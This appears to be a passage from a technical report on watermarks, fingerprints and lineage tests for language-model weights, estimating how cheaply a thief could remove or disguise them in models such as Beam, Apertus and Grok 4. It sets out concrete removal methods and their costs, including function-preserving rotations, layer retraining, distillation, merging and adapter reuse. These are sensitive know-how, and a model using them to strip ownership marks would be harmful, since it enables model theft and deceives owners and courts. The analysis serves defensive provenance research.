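The layer-by-layer curves are also easy to disguise. Multiplying a normalisation layer's factors by 3 and dividing the next matrices by 3 leaves the model's output unchanged but cuts those matrices' standard deviation to a third. A thief could choose a different multiplier for every layer and give the curves almost any shape. Thakur and Khoury's score doesn't change when someone shuffles or rescales hidden units, but rotating the embeddings turns M into RᵀMR, which can change the score.

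These rewrites need almost no computation. Shuffling only moves numbers around. Multiplying N weights by a rotation of width d takes about 2Nd operations, while training on one token takes 6N, so the rotation takes as much computation as training on d/3 tokens. For Llama 2 7B, which has width 4,096, that is about 1,400 tokens, less than a billionth of its 2-trillion-token training run.

The ratio also falls as models grow. If depth grows in proportion to width, width grows as the cube root of the parameter count N. If training data also grows in proportion to N, the ratio for a full rotation falls as N^(−2/3), or by a factor of about 4.6 for each tenfold increase in N.

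Many marks written into the weights are just as vulnerable to rewriting, including DeepSigns and those that Yan and colleagues attacked with dummy neurons. But rewriting the weights alone can't remove a trigger fingerprint or a text watermark, because the model still gives the same answers. To hide both kinds of evidence, a thief has to retrain the model to suppress the fingerprint or watermark and rewrite the weights to obscure their origin.

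### Aligning the models first

The reply to function-preserving rewrites is to stop assuming that the hidden units are in their original order. Zhu and colleagues' aligned test uses the structure of the feed-forward layers in most recent language models, which calculate

D(σ(Gx) ⊙ Ux)

where σ is an activation function and ⊙ multiplies two lists entry by entry. Each hidden unit has a row in the gate matrix G and another in the matrix U. If a thief moves one row without the other, the model's output changes.

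The test runs ordinary text through both models and matches their hidden units twice, once from the gate values and once from the values of Ux. It then checks whether the two matchings agree. For related models, both matchings recover whatever shuffle was applied to the units, so they agree. For unrelated models, the two matchings are usually unrelated too.

The aligned test found all 69 related pairs and still worked after the six rewrites. It also works on models of different widths and depths, and on individual layers. Meta reported that it had made Llama 3.2 3B by pruning Llama 3.1 8B. The test matched all 28 layers of the smaller model to layers in the larger one and showed that layers 11, 17, 23 and 29 were missing.

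The statistical guarantee is weaker. The scores for the 141 unrelated pairs were spread almost evenly between 0 and 1, so they behaved like p-values, but no theorem guarantees that they will. A sample of 141 pairs can show that false matches are uncommon, but it can't show that a score of 10⁻³⁰⁰ has anything like that probability of arising by chance. Independent models might also learn some of the same features, which could make their gate and Ux matchings agree slightly. In the OLMo comparison, the aligned score fell from 0.81 to 0.44, 0.34 and then 0.03 as training continued. Four values are too few to establish a trend, and the fully trained models in the larger comparison didn't have this problem, but it would be useful to check longer runs.

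The aligned test may also miss rewrites that nobody has thought of. Zhu and colleagues acknowledge that they can't list every change that preserves a model's output. For example, reversing the sign of a unit's row in U and of its column in D leaves the output unchanged but makes the unit look like the opposite of its counterpart. A matching that favours high positive similarity could then fail, although ignoring the sign would fix it. Thieves and testers can both make such changes with little effort, so the result depends on which side knows the other's latest method.

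Undoing a rotation directly doesn't work well. Zhu and colleagues searched for the rotation that best aligned two models' weights, but they also found rotations that aligned unrelated models.

### Retraining layers from scratch

A more determined thief might throw away parts of the stolen network and train replacements. Zhu and colleagues tried this on Vicuna 1.5. They replaced a feed-forward layer with a randomly initialised one of twice the width and trained it to reproduce the old layer's outputs on random inputs. They did this for each of the 32 layers in turn, leaving the others unchanged.

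The aligned test still recognised every replacement. The score was 10⁻¹⁷⁴ or lower in 31 layers and about 10⁻²⁶ in the remaining one, layer 31. But that layer's replacement was a poor copy, with nearly 200 times the error of the next worst. Apparently, a new layer that learns to do the same job ends up with hidden units that behave much like the old ones.

Each replacement trained for 10,000 steps on 5,000 inputs per step, or 50 million inputs in total. Training replacements for all 32 layers takes about as many operations as training the whole model on 75 million tokens. This is roughly 40 millionths of the computation used to train Llama 2, but more than MEraser needs.

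The experiment replaced one layer at a time, so it doesn't show what happens when a thief retrains the whole network. Each new layer had to accept the old layer's inputs and produce its outputs, so it inherited the internal representation used by the rest of the model. A thief who retrained several layers together could change the representation between them, which might hide more of the ancestry but would probably take more computation.

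### Distillation into fresh weights

The surest way to remove signs of ancestry from the weights is to train a new, randomly initialised model to imitate the stolen one. Only the outputs have to match, so the two models can have different hidden units. The new model counts as independent under Zhu and colleagues' definition, and Thakur and Khoury's distilled models scored like unrelated ones.

Distillation of this kind takes a large share of the computation used in the original training. In Thakur and Khoury's GPT-2 experiments, the original models made three passes through a collection of children's stories and the distilled ones made two. Running the original to produce the targets adds a third to the computation needed to train a copy of the same size. If both used the same stories, distillation took about 89% as much computation as the original training. In their experiments with smaller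 networks, distillation used half as many passes as the original training, and the figure was about 67%. They chose these settings for a benchmark and didn't look for the least computation that would give an equally good copy, so a thief might need less.

A smaller copy takes less computation to make. If it has a tenth of the original's parameters and learns from as many tokens as the original did, making it takes 43% as much computation as training the original did, most of it to run the stolen model. Because it is smaller, though, the copy is likely to be less capable.

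A thief can also fine-tune somebody else's open model on the stolen model's answers. A lineage test would then correctly trace the result to the open model, but not to the stolen one. This takes much less computation when the open model is already nearly as good as the stolen one, but then the theft also saved the thief less.

Distillation can leave a text watermark in place, as te Lintelo and colleagues found with WoE. A thief who distills a model can therefore remove the evidence in its weights but still carry the text watermark over to the new model.

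### What a lineage test can prove

Weight-based tests require the suspect model's weights. If a thief only sells access to the model through a website, the owner might need a leak, a voluntary disclosure or a court order to run the test. If the owner's model is private, someone, perhaps an independent auditor, would also need access to its weights.

The tests also give little evidence of which model descends from which. Two fine-tuned versions of Llama 2 count as related even though neither developer copied the other. Release dates, training records or other evidence would be needed to show which model came first.

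Proving that one model descends from another doesn't prove theft. Miqu descends from Llama 2, but Meta had published Llama 2's weights for others to build on. The leak was of Mistral's own version, which was released without permission, and the match with Llama 2 is irrelevant to that. Whether building on a model breaks the rules depends on the licence and on what the developers said about the new model's origin.

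### The dispute over Pangu Pro MoE

In a public dispute in 2025, Yoon and colleagues, writing as the Honest AGI Community, accused Huawei of deriving its Pangu Pro MoE model from Alibaba's Qwen2.5-14B by upcycling. They also argued that Huawei's technical report, which described a model trained on 13 trillion tokens, gave a false account of how the model was developed.

Yoon and colleagues' main evidence is the correlation between the two models' attention curves, which averages 0.927 (0.867 for queries, 0.928 for keys, 0.939 for values and 0.973 for outputs). Most of the other pairs among the twelve models they compared were between 0.3 and 0.7. They also found similar patterns in the feed-forward layers. The two models use different tokenizers, which they tried to explain by guessing that Huawei had reinitialised the embeddings of tokens that didn't match.

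Huawei's Noah's Ark Lab, which developed Pangu, denied the accusation in July 2025. It said that it had not made the model by further training another company's model, and that it had followed the licences of the open-source code it used.

The correlation is high enough to justify an investigation, but it is much weaker evidence than the hidden-unit match between Miqu and Llama 2. Standard deviations often change gradually from layer to layer, so two unrelated models with similar trends can have a high correlation. Chen and colleagues found that the method's scores for unrelated models overlapped with those for different-sized models from the same series. Li and colleagues got a score of 0.950 for two small models from different random seeds, higher than the Pangu average, and only 0.489 for a pair that shared a seed. Yoon and colleagues themselves warn against relying on the method for models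 with fewer than 1 billion parameters, so those small-model errors may not apply to Pangu.

Both companies released their weights, so outsiders can run stronger tests. Upcycling usually copies a dense model's feed-forward layers into the experts, and the aligned test can compare individual layers even when their widths differ. If thousands of hidden units in Pangu matched units in Qwen2.5-14B, independent training would be very hard to believe. Finding no matches would support Huawei's account, unless someone had disguised or retrained the copied layers.

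## Designs that make a mark more expensive to remove

The removal cost ratio will keep falling as models grow unless R grows as fast as D. A mark that takes ten times as many tokens to remove at every model size makes the ratio ten times higher, but the ratio still falls at the same rate. Researchers have tried to make marks harder to remove by taking longer to insert them, by inserting thousands at once and by training them to survive a particular change. Others have looked for proofs that a mark can't be removed.

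### Inserting the mark for longer

Gloaguen and colleagues tested whether a longer insertion run makes the green-list watermark last longer. They marked GPT-2, a small early language model, in three ways. A standard run distilled the watermark into the trained model with about 40 million tokens, and a long run did the same with about 9 billion. A third run trained the model from random weights on 9 billion tokens, with the watermark present from the start. The table gives detection rates for general text at a false-positive rate of 1%, based on 1,000 passages.

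| Fine-tuning after insertion | Standard run | Long run | Marked from the start |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 99% | 100% | 100% |
| Web text, 500 steps | 74% | 90% | 89% |
| Web text, 2,500 steps | 47% | 63% | 57% |
| Maths, 500 steps | 80% | 95% | 98% |
| Maths, 2,500 steps | 48% | 81% | 91% |

The long run used about 225 times as many insertion tokens as the standard one, but its mark lasted less than five times as long. After 2,500 steps on web text, its detection rate was 63%, below the standard mark's 74% after 500 steps. If R grows as a power of the number of insertion tokens, the exponent is below 0.3, since 225^0.3 is about 5.

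An owner could mark the model throughout training, so that the number of insertion tokens equals D. Ignoring any effect of model size, the ratio would then fall at least as fast as D^(−0.7), or by a factor of five or more for each tenfold increase in training data.

Even this may be too optimistic, because the benefit of longer insertion soon levelled off. Gloaguen and colleagues tested the mark at intervals during a long insertion run. The version after about 1.4 billion tokens lasted longer than the standard mark, and slightly longer than versions inserted over several times as many tokens.

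Watermarking the model from the start of training helped most against fine-tuning on maths. Gloaguen and colleagues suggest that a model trained only on marked predictions doesn't lose the watermark in general text when it is fine-tuned on unmarked maths. This would help an owner whose customers build specialised models, but a thief can fine-tune on web text instead. Fine-tuning on web text for 2,500 steps cut detection from 100% to 57%. If the batches were the same size as in the Llama 2 tests, that run used 41 million tokens, or 0.46% of the tokens used to train the model.

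Marking a model from the start also takes a lot of computation, because distillation needs a trained teacher model to imitate. If the owner first trains an unmarked teacher of the same size on the same number of tokens, the two training runs and the teacher's predictions take about 2.3 times as much computation as training one model.

### Inserting thousands of fingerprints

Nasery and colleagues inserted 24,576 fingerprints into Llama 3.1 8B, about a hundred times as many as earlier designs could add, with little loss on general benchmarks. Each fingerprint has a 16-token prompt and a one-token answer, so 40 passes over the whole set, the most they allowed, take only about 17 million tokens. They also mixed in some ordinary text to protect the model's abilities.

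With this many fingerprints, a thief has to erase nearly all of them. Suppose a model has 8,192 fingerprints, and each has a 1% chance of surviving an attack, independently of the others. About 82 should survive. An unmarked model would also give some of the secret answers by chance. If it does so for 1.4% of the prompts, the average probability the original model assigned to its secret answers, it will match about 115 times, with a standard deviation of about 11. The survivors raise the total by more than seven standard deviations, so the owner can still identify the model. If the model had only ten fingerprints, the same attack would erase all of them about 90% of the time.

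But erasing thousands of fingerprints may not take many more tokens than erasing a few. Suppose that survival falls exponentially during the attack, so that the number left from an initial M is

M · e^(−R/τ)

where τ is the number of tokens that reduces survival by a factor of e, about 2.7. To keep the total within five standard deviations of chance, the thief can leave about 53 survivors out of 8,192, which requires an R of 5.0τ. With 1,024 fingerprints, the limit is about 19 survivors and R is 4.0τ. Eight times as many fingerprints therefore raise R by only about a quarter. To raise R tenfold, from 4τ to 40τ, the owner would need about 10³⁴ fingerprints.

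These calculations assume that each fingerprint survives independently of the others, which is doubtful. Nasery and colleagues found that fine-tuning tended to erase the fingerprints whose answers had the lowest probability in the marked model. The rest are probably harder to erase, so R could be higher than the formula gives. In their tests, survival fell roughly with the logarithm of the number of fine-tuning samples, which is slower than an exponential decline. But the fingerprints all have a similar form, and an attack such as MEraser, which disturbs the model's answers to almost everything, might erase most of them together.

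The formal guarantee against false accusations is also weaker than the 1.4% figure implies. Nasery and colleagues chose each answer at random from k unusual but sensible tokens. If the choice stays secret, an unmarked model has at most a 1/k chance of matching it, so the probability of at least m matches is no more than

exp(−(2/M)(m − M/k)²)

With k = 3, the value used in the experiments, the owner needs 2,969 of the 8,192 fingerprints to match, or 36%, to guarantee a false-positive rate of one in a million. More than 60% survived ordinary fine-tuning on Alpaca, so the owner would pass this test easily, but a thief would only have to bring the share below 36%. A larger k strengthens the guarantee but makes the answers less natural and eventually harms the model.

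Having many fingerprints also allows more ownership checks, since each check may reveal some of the prompts, which a thief can then block. It also helps when an owner gives differently marked copies to many companies and several of them compare their copies' answers to find the fingerprints. In a simulation with 2,048 copies, Nasery and colleagues put each fingerprint in a random 24% of the copies. When three companies compared answers, they could nearly always identify at least one of the three once there were more than 2,048 fingerprints in total, or about 500 per copy.

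### Training against a known change

If an owner knows how people are likely to change the model, the insertion run can include that change. Scharff, Gloaguen and colleagues (2026), in *Making Open-Source Text LLM Watermarks Durable Against Merging*, did this for merging. At each step, they mix the weights being trained, θ, with the unmarked original, θ₀:

θ_M = αθ + (1 − α)θ₀

The training procedure draws α at random between 0.1 and 1, measures how well the merged model θ_M imitates green-list output, and uses the error to adjust θ. The watermark therefore has to work even when the marked model contributes only a small share of the merged weights.

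They compared this method with standard distillation in Llama 3.1 8B Instruct. In one test, they fine-tuned the marked model separately on German and on maths, then merged the two resulting models with equal weight. The table gives detection rates at a false-positive rate of 1%.

| Model | Text tested | Standard distillation | Trained against merging |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marked model, unchanged | English | 98.7% | 98.0% |
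| Merge of German and maths versions | English | 34.8% | 47.0% |
| Merge of German and maths versions | German | 21.6% | 70.4% |
| Merge of German and maths versions | Maths | 8.3% | 53.0% |
| German version alone | English | 35.4% | 33.8% |
| Maths version alone | English | 34.9% | 36.1% |

With the new method, the merged model had a stronger watermark than either of the fine-tuned models that went into it. The watermark probably recovered because merging halves the changes made by each fine-tuning run. When models with two other distilled watermarks were merged equally with the unmarked original, the method raised their detection rates from about 7% and 2% to nearly 90%.

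But it gave almost no protection against fine-tuning, which reduced both versions to about 35% on English text. Merging takes almost no compute for a thief who has a suitable second model. Blocking it forces the thief to fine-tune instead, which raises R from almost nothing to a few million tokens, at least for hiding the watermark in single passages, but doesn't make R grow with D.

Inserting the mark takes the owner little computation. Standard distillation and the new method each used about 164 million tokens, but standard distillation took about 16 processor-hours and the new method about 48. Some of the extra time was probably spent moving the unmarked model in and out of the processors' memory.

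Nasery and colleagues used the same idea against fine-tuning by simulating a short fine-tuning run on unrelated data while inserting the fingerprints. After real fine-tuning, 99.3% of 1,024 fingerprints survived, compared with 97.1% without the simulation. They assumed a thief who fine-tunes on general data without trying to remove the fingerprints, so the result is little evidence of how well they resist deliberate removal. Scharff and colleagues also say that PRO, a method by Jiaqi Xue and colleagues, makes text watermarks more durable against fine-tuning. Greater durability would raise R, but the ratio would still fall as training runs grow unless R grew with them.

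### Guarantees within a fixed distance

A new attack can still remove a mark that the owner trained to resist known attacks. Bansal, Chiang and colleagues (2022), in *Certified Neural Network Watermarks with Randomized Smoothing*, tried to avoid this by proving that a trigger mark in an image classifier survives every change to the weights up to a given size.

To check for the mark, the owner makes many copies of the suspect network, adds random Gaussian noise to the weights of each and measures the share of trigger images that get the secret labels. The median of these shares decides whether the mark is present. If h_q(θ) is the share below which a fraction q of the noisy copies fall, then for any change δ smaller than ε,

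h_0.5(θ + δ) ≥ h_Φ(−ε/σ)(θ)

where σ is the standard deviation of the noise and Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. This holds because a small shift in the weights changes the distribution of noisy copies only slightly. With σ and ε both equal to 1, Φ(−1) is about 0.16. On CIFAR-10, the noisy copies at that point in the ranking still gave the secret labels for 51% of the triggers. No change smaller than 1 can therefore bring the median below 51%. The guarantee fell to 5% at a distance of 1.2.

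Ordinary fine-tuning moves a network much further than a distance of 1. One pass over the data moved the CIFAR-10 network by 2.85 at a learning rate of 0.0001 and by 19.93 at 0.001. Bansal and colleagues estimate that an attacker leaves the guaranteed region after 0.03 to 0.3 passes. The owner trained for 100 passes over the same amount of data, so the upper figure is 0.3% of the original training.

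The attacker may get out much sooner. Bansal and colleagues used the Adam optimiser, whose first step moves nearly every weight by about the full learning rate. Their network, a ResNet-18, has about 11 million weights, so a single step at 0.001 covers a distance of about

0.001 × √11,000,000 ≈ 3.3

The distance a full training step covers grows with the square root of the number of parameters. In a 7-billion-parameter language model, a full step at a learning rate of 0.00001 would cover about 0.8. The distance within which the watermark is guaranteed to survive would have to grow equally fast just to cover the same number of steps at a given learning rate.

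It may be impossible to extend the guarantee far enough. Bansal and colleagues found a change of size 1.8 to the weights that reduced the network's accuracy to 8.4%, no better than guessing among ten classes, and concluded that a larger guarantee would be meaningless. Fine-tuning can move the weights ten times as far and still leave a good classifier because it moves them in less harmful directions, but a guarantee based only on distance has to cover the harmful directions too.

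The mark often lasted much longer than its guarantee. After 50 passes of fine-tuning on CIFAR-10, half as many as in the original training, the noisy check still found all the triggers, but ordinary queries, without the added noise, found only about 10%. On the harder CIFAR-100, the mark disappeared at the higher learning rate. Fifty passes of training on the network's own labels, combined with strong regularisation, made the noisy check fail on all three datasets tested. Inserting the mark roughly doubled the training time and lowered CIFAR-10 accuracy from 89.3% to 86.0%.

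### A proof that depends on what the thief knows

Christ and colleagues prove that Unremovable, their watermark for open language models, cannot be removed by an attacker whose knowledge is limited. The watermark uses an extra bias layer that gives secret amounts to tokens. The detector adds up these amounts for a text's tokens and checks whether the total is unusually high.

The proof assumes that the thief is uncertain about what ideal text looks like, and so can't tell whether the model favours a word because of the watermark or because good writing uses it often. Random changes to the scores would damage the text without reliably cancelling the watermark. Gloaguen and colleagues describe this as protection against random adversaries and consider the setting unrealistic.

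Real thieves know more than the proof assumes, because they can recognise the added bias layer and switch it off. Bakshi and colleagues add that someone could reverse-engineer the fixed preferences, which are the same in every context.

A thief can also get examples of unmarked writing from ordinary web text. In tests by Gloaguen and colleagues on Llama 2 7B, 500 steps of full fine-tuning on about 8 million tokens of web text cut Unremovable's detection rate from 98% to 24%, at a 5% false-positive rate. LoRA left detection at 94% after the same number of steps, probably because it didn't train the bias layer.

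The proof doesn't give a minimum value for R. If its assumption holds, extra computation doesn't help the thief, but a thief who knows the original scores can remove the mark with almost no computation. OpenStamp avoids this weakness as long as its owner keeps the original layer private. Experiments support its resistance to fine-tuning, but there is no proof that removal requires a minimum amount of computation.

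### Tying removal to the whole training run

None of these designs has been shown to make removal cost grow in proportion to training cost. This is difficult because the thief starts with everything the model learned in training and only needs to change the mark. For R to grow with D, removing the mark would have to destroy abilities that took much of the training run to learn, or require training a new model.

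Song and colleagues aimed for the first of these with SAME, but tested removal on only one model size. For the second, Bansal and colleagues point to an earlier image-classifier mark by Lukas and two colleagues that survives even when a thief trains a copy from scratch on the stolen network's outputs. The owner has to train 72 networks to build this mark, and an attack that edits the stolen weights directly might still remove it with less computation than training a copy.

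Showing that R grows with D would require the same experiment as measuring b, which uses models of several sizes. The larger models would have to be trained on more data, and the attacks would have to target the design.

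## What the cost ratio implies for frontier language models

Estimating R/D takes only two token counts, so it can be done for any large model whose developer has published the size of the training run. The best-documented cases are open models, whose weights are public and don't need to be stolen, but a private model with the same design and training would have the same ratio.

### Two large open models

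*Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes Beam, a mixture-of-experts model from the company Reflection with 501.3 billion parameters, 23.4 billion of them active for each token. Reflection pretrained it on 23.8 trillion tokens in 21.9 days, using 6,144 Nvidia GB300 processors for a total of about 3.2 million GPU-hours (hours on a single graphics processor). With N as the active parameters, 6ND gives 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations.

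*Apertus* (2025) describes a dense model with 70 billion parameters, trained on 15 trillion tokens. The developers estimate that training took 6.74 × 10²⁴ operations, 7% more than 6ND, and about 6 million GPU-hours, not counting failures and downtime.

Most removal experiments used models with about 7 billion parameters, so any R for frontier models is an extrapolation. The first of the table's four values, about 500 thousand tokens, is a single pass over MEraser's 900 samples. The second, roughly 100 million, is MEraser's longest run of about 11 million tokens scaled to Beam's size, if R grows as the square root of total parameters. The third, 10 billion, is a hundred times larger. The fourth, 37.5% of D, is the amount of further training after which Zhu and colleagues could still trace Llemma to Llama 2. Ratios are in parts per million, and GPU-hours are calculated assuming that the thief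 trains as efficiently as the developer did.

| Removal tokens (extrapolated) | Beam, ratio | Beam, GPU-hours | Apertus 70B, ratio | Apertus 70B, GPU-hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 thousand | 0.021 | 0.07 | 0.033 | 0.2 |
| 100 million | 4.2 | 14 | 6.7 | 40 |
| 10 billion | 420 | 1,400 | 670 | 4,000 |
| 37.5% of D | 375,000 | 1.2 million | 375,000 | 2.3 million |

Each step of Beam's pretraining processed about 50 million tokens, and the cluster averaged one step every four seconds. A removal run of 100 million tokens therefore equals about two steps, or eight seconds of the original run. *Language Models Learn to Improve Language Models* (2026) prices rental of Nvidia's B200, a similar processor, at $14.21 an hour. At that rate, the 100-million-token run costs about $190 and the 10-billion-token run about $19,000, compared with $46 million for the pretraining.

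R would still be a small fraction of D even if b were much larger. If R grew as the square of total parameters, as it seems to for general knowledge, MEraser's longest run would become about 55 billion tokens, or 0.23% of D.

Few organisations, however, could afford to hide a model's ancestry by ordinary training, as in the last row of the table. For comparison, *Apertus 1.5* (2026) used 1.5 million GPU-hours for continued pretraining of its 70-billion-parameter model, a quarter of what the first version took.

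Parameter count is a poor predictor of the ratio for models like these. The larger model in *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) has 1.6 trillion parameters (49 billion active) and trained on 33 trillion tokens, while the smaller has 284 billion (13 billion active) and trained on 32 trillion. A removal run of 100 million tokens gives a ratio of 3.0 parts per million for the larger model and 3.1 for the smaller. The 1/N rule was based on about 20 training tokens per parameter, but Apertus, Beam and the two DeepSeek models had between 214 and about 2,500 per active parameter.

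### Adding reinforcement learning to the denominator

Reinforcement learning took more GPU-hours than pretraining did for Beam. Reflection used about 10,500 GPUs for roughly four weeks, or 7.1 million GPU-hours. DeepSeek-R1-Zero's reinforcement learning, by the earlier estimate, used only about 0.2% as much computation as a large pretraining run. Palazzolo reports in *Why xAI Spent So Much on Reinforcement Learning* that xAI said it used ten times as much computation on reinforcement learning for Grok 4 as for Grok 3.

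Someone who steals the finished model avoids both stages of training. Together, the stages took 10.3 million GPU-hours for Beam, which lowers the ratio in hours for the 100-million-token run from 4.2 to 1.3 parts per million. The ratio in operations is harder to calculate because most of the GPUs in the second stage generated the model's attempts at tasks. For each GPU that updated the weights, Reflection used between 3.9 and 5.4 to run the model.

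### A rough calculation for Grok 4

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI development, estimates that xAI used about 5 × 10²⁶ operations to train Grok 4 and calls this the largest known training run. That is about 150 times as many operations as Beam's pretraining used. In a separate analysis, Epoch AI estimates that the run took 246 million hours on Nvidia H100 processors and cost $490 million. It warns of significant uncertainty because the estimates are based largely on xAI's public statements, which are often vague.

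The two estimates fit together only if the hardware ran very efficiently. To convert operations to money, Epoch AI uses

cost = operations / (peak speed × utilisation × 3,600) × price per GPU-hour

Utilisation is the share of a processor's peak speed that goes into useful arithmetic. At a peak of 9.89 × 10¹⁴ operations a second, 246 million processor-hours produce 5 × 10²⁶ operations only if utilisation is 57%. Reflection reached 21% in steady pretraining, so the estimate of operations may be too high or the estimate of hours too low. Lower-precision arithmetic could also explain part of the gap.

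Epoch AI's estimates don't include Grok 4's parameter count, which affects how much computation it takes to remove a watermark. The table assumes 2 trillion active parameters, the size at which a model following Hoffmann and colleagues' rule would take 5 × 10²⁶ operations to train. Grok 4 probably has fewer active parameters and so takes less computation to fine-tune, so the table probably overstates the ratio.

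| Removal tokens (extrapolated) | Ratio, parts per million | H100-hours | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 thousand | 0.012 | 3 | $6 |
| 100 million | 2.4 | 590 | $1,200 |
| 10 billion | 240 | 59,000 | $120,000 |
| 37.5% of the training computation | 375,000 | 92 million | $184 million |

With 200 billion active parameters, the first three rows would be a tenth as large.

Grok 4 dates from July 2025, and newer closed models may have used more computation in training. Epoch AI finds that training computation for frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020. If developers followed the 20-token rule and R stayed constant, the ratio would fall by a factor of √5, or about 2.2, each year. Real models may not follow this path, since the two DeepSeek models were trained on similar amounts of data.

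### Costs that the token count leaves out

A thief's hardware will probably run less efficiently than the owner's. *Supercharging Olmo-core for Efficient and Scalable MoE Training* (2026) explains why mixture-of-experts models are especially sensitive to this. Compared with a dense layer that does the same arithmetic, a mixture-of-experts layer reads more weights from memory and uses each for fewer tokens. Larger batches spread these reads over more tokens, but removal runs tend to use small batches. With a batch of 4,096 tokens, each of the 256 experts in a Beam layer would process only 128 tokens on average.

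If the thief's processors reach 1% of their peak speed, compared with an average of about 13% over Beam's pretraining run, removal with 100 million tokens takes about 170 GPU-hours instead of 14. That is 54 parts per million of the pretraining hours, and it costs around $2,500.

Memory is a bigger obstacle. Reflection stored each weight in both 16-bit and 32-bit form, along with 32-bit optimiser values. Assuming two optimiser values and one 16-bit gradient per weight, full fine-tuning needs 16 bytes per weight, or 8 terabytes for Beam and nearly 26 for the larger DeepSeek model. Just holding this data takes 100 processors with 80 gigabytes each for Beam and 320 for DeepSeek. The full fine-tuning of the DeepSeek-V4 models described in *SLAI T-Rex* (2026) ran on one of Huawei's Ascend SuperPOD clusters.

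A thief can rent a cluster briefly, though. At the B200 price above, renting 128 processors for a day costs about $44,000. If they ran as efficiently as Reflection's, they could process over 20 billion tokens in that day. At that rate, training on 100 million tokens would take under seven minutes, and starting the job could take longer. Beam's run typically needed about an hour to restart and return to full speed after an interruption.

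For medium-sized models, ordinary memory can replace some of the more expensive GPU memory. *OOM* (2026) presents a system for fully training mixture-of-experts models that moves data in and out of the host computer's memory. Its standard test trains a 35-billion-parameter model on four GPUs. One of the test machines had four 24-gigabyte consumer GPUs and about a terabyte of ordinary memory.

### Knowing when every mark is gone

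A thief without the key can't confirm that a mark is gone and may not know how many there are. If a model has k marks and an attack removes each with probability q, independently of the others, the chance of removing them all is qᵏ. An attack with a 90% chance of removing a single mark has only a 59% chance of removing all of five. For a 99% chance of removing all five, the thief needs a 99.8% chance of removing each.

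The owner can't add marks without limit, because every extra test is another chance of a false accusation. Ten independent tests, each with a 5% false-positive rate, would together flag 40% of innocent models. Keeping the overall rate at 5% means lowering each test's rate to about 0.5%, which makes weakened marks harder to detect.

A thief could test an attack by adding their own marks to the stolen copy. They would insert a fingerprint or watermark of every published type, attack the model until all of these had disappeared, then continue for longer in case the owner's marks were more durable. A hundred such rounds, at 100 million tokens each, would total 10 billion tokens, or 0.042% of Beam's training tokens.

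A thief learns little about an unpublished watermark design from practice, and more computation doesn't entirely solve that problem. The thief may have to release the model and risk the owner identifying it. Zhang and colleagues add that a thief has to avoid suspicious side effects, such as unusual delays or strange patterns in the model's output. Uncertainty about hidden marks may therefore be a much stronger deterrent to a company with a reputation to lose than to an anonymous uploader.

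### Damage to abilities from reinforcement learning

Modern post-training gives a model abilities that a removal run could damage without the thief noticing. Beam made more than 100 million attempts at tasks during reinforcement learning, and Reflection says that tool use, web browsing and breaking problems into parts developed during this stage. MEraser's repair data consist of 600 ordinary conversations. Training a strong model on answers worse than its own could make its own answers worse.

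Perplexity would probably not reveal this damage, because a model can still predict a web page well after losing the ability to carry out a long programming task. Zhang and colleagues also used benchmarks such as SuperGLUE and SciQ, but these consist of short questions. A thief would need to test the abilities that made the model worth stealing, and long tasks take much more computation than short questions.

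Springer and colleagues' results suggest the damage could be substantial. After instruction tuning, OLMo-1B models pretrained on 3 trillion tokens performed about as well as those pretrained on 1.5 trillion, so fine-tuning had in effect cancelled the benefit of half the pretraining. The decline began at about 2,500 tokens per parameter. DeepSeek's smaller V4 model is close to that level if only active parameters are counted, but has 113 tokens per parameter if all are counted. Springer and colleagues tested dense base models, so their results don't show which count matters, or how well abilities from reinforcement learning survive fine-tuning.

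Repair may not require repeating the reinforcement learning. DeepSeek trained separate specialist models for areas such as maths and coding, then trained a single model to match their predictions on text the single model had written. Reflection also used this method, called on-policy distillation. A thief could use the intact stolen copy as the teacher. Each token would take about 10N operations, with 2N for writing it, 2N for running the teacher and 6N for training. Repairing Beam with 10 billion tokens would therefore take 0.07% of its pretraining operations.

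A trigger fingerprint should stay erased during this repair, but a text watermark could return because the teacher's predictions contain it. These expectations are based on how the method works, and an experiment on a strong model would have to confirm that the repair restores what the attack damaged.

If distillation failed, the thief might have to repeat some of the reinforcement learning. Repeating even 1% of Beam's would take about 71,000 GPU-hours, which is about 50 times as many as the 10-billion-token run and 0.7% of the hours for pretraining and reinforcement learning combined. The thief would also need tasks and somewhere to run them. Reflection used more than 20 computing clusters for this. Of all the extra costs, repeating reinforcement learning seems most likely to push the cost of removal above 1% of the cost of the original training.

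### Ways to make removal cheaper

For very large models, LoRA's main saving is in memory. Beam's weights take 1 terabyte at 16 bits each, or about 250 gigabytes at 4 bits. The 4-bit version would fit on a server with eight 80-gigabyte processors, with room for the small added matrices. *MoE²-LoRA* (2026), which tests a variant of LoRA, reports that training 39 million added parameters for a 30-billion-parameter model took two and a half to three hours on one such server.

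An attacker can also spread the cost by reusing MEraser's erasing adapter on several stolen models. Knowing the marking scheme can save even more, as with Unremovable's extra layer. Owners therefore have a reason to keep their designs secret, but a court or the public will trust a test more if outside experts can examine it. An owner could publish a cryptographic hash of the detector and key before releasing the model, then reveal both in a dispute. The hash would prove that the owner hadn't invented the test after seeing the suspect model.

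### What a removable mark can still do

A watermark that costs a few hundred dollars to remove can still reveal copying by people who don't try to remove it. Someone who renames a model and uploads it may not know it has a watermark or may not check. For undisclosed copies such as Llama3-V, surviving quantization and ordinary fine-tuning matters more than surviving a deliberate attack.

Marks can also identify the source of a leak. If Mistral had put a different fingerprint in each partner firm's copy, it could have traced the leaked Miqu file to the firm it came from, unless the leaker had altered the file first. If the owner saves a copy of the first upload, the evidence in it remains even if other people later fine-tune or disguise the model.

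A fingerprint and a lineage test can support each other. A fingerprint match found through a paid interface might persuade a court to order the seller to hand over the weights for a lineage test. A fingerprint could also have shown that the Miqu file came from Mistral's version of Llama 2, a question the lineage test left open.

None of these uses requires removal to cost as much as retraining. To meet that standard, a mark on Beam would have to survive 23.8 trillion tokens of further training by the thief, about 240,000 times as many as in the 100-million-token run. Even Zhang and colleagues' 10% limit would be 2.4 trillion tokens. An owner who relies on a mark alone to stop a well-funded thief needs something close to the retraining standard, but one who is tracing a leak needs the mark to last only until someone finds the file. The mark's false-positive rate must also be low enough that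 the owner doesn't accuse the wrong partner.
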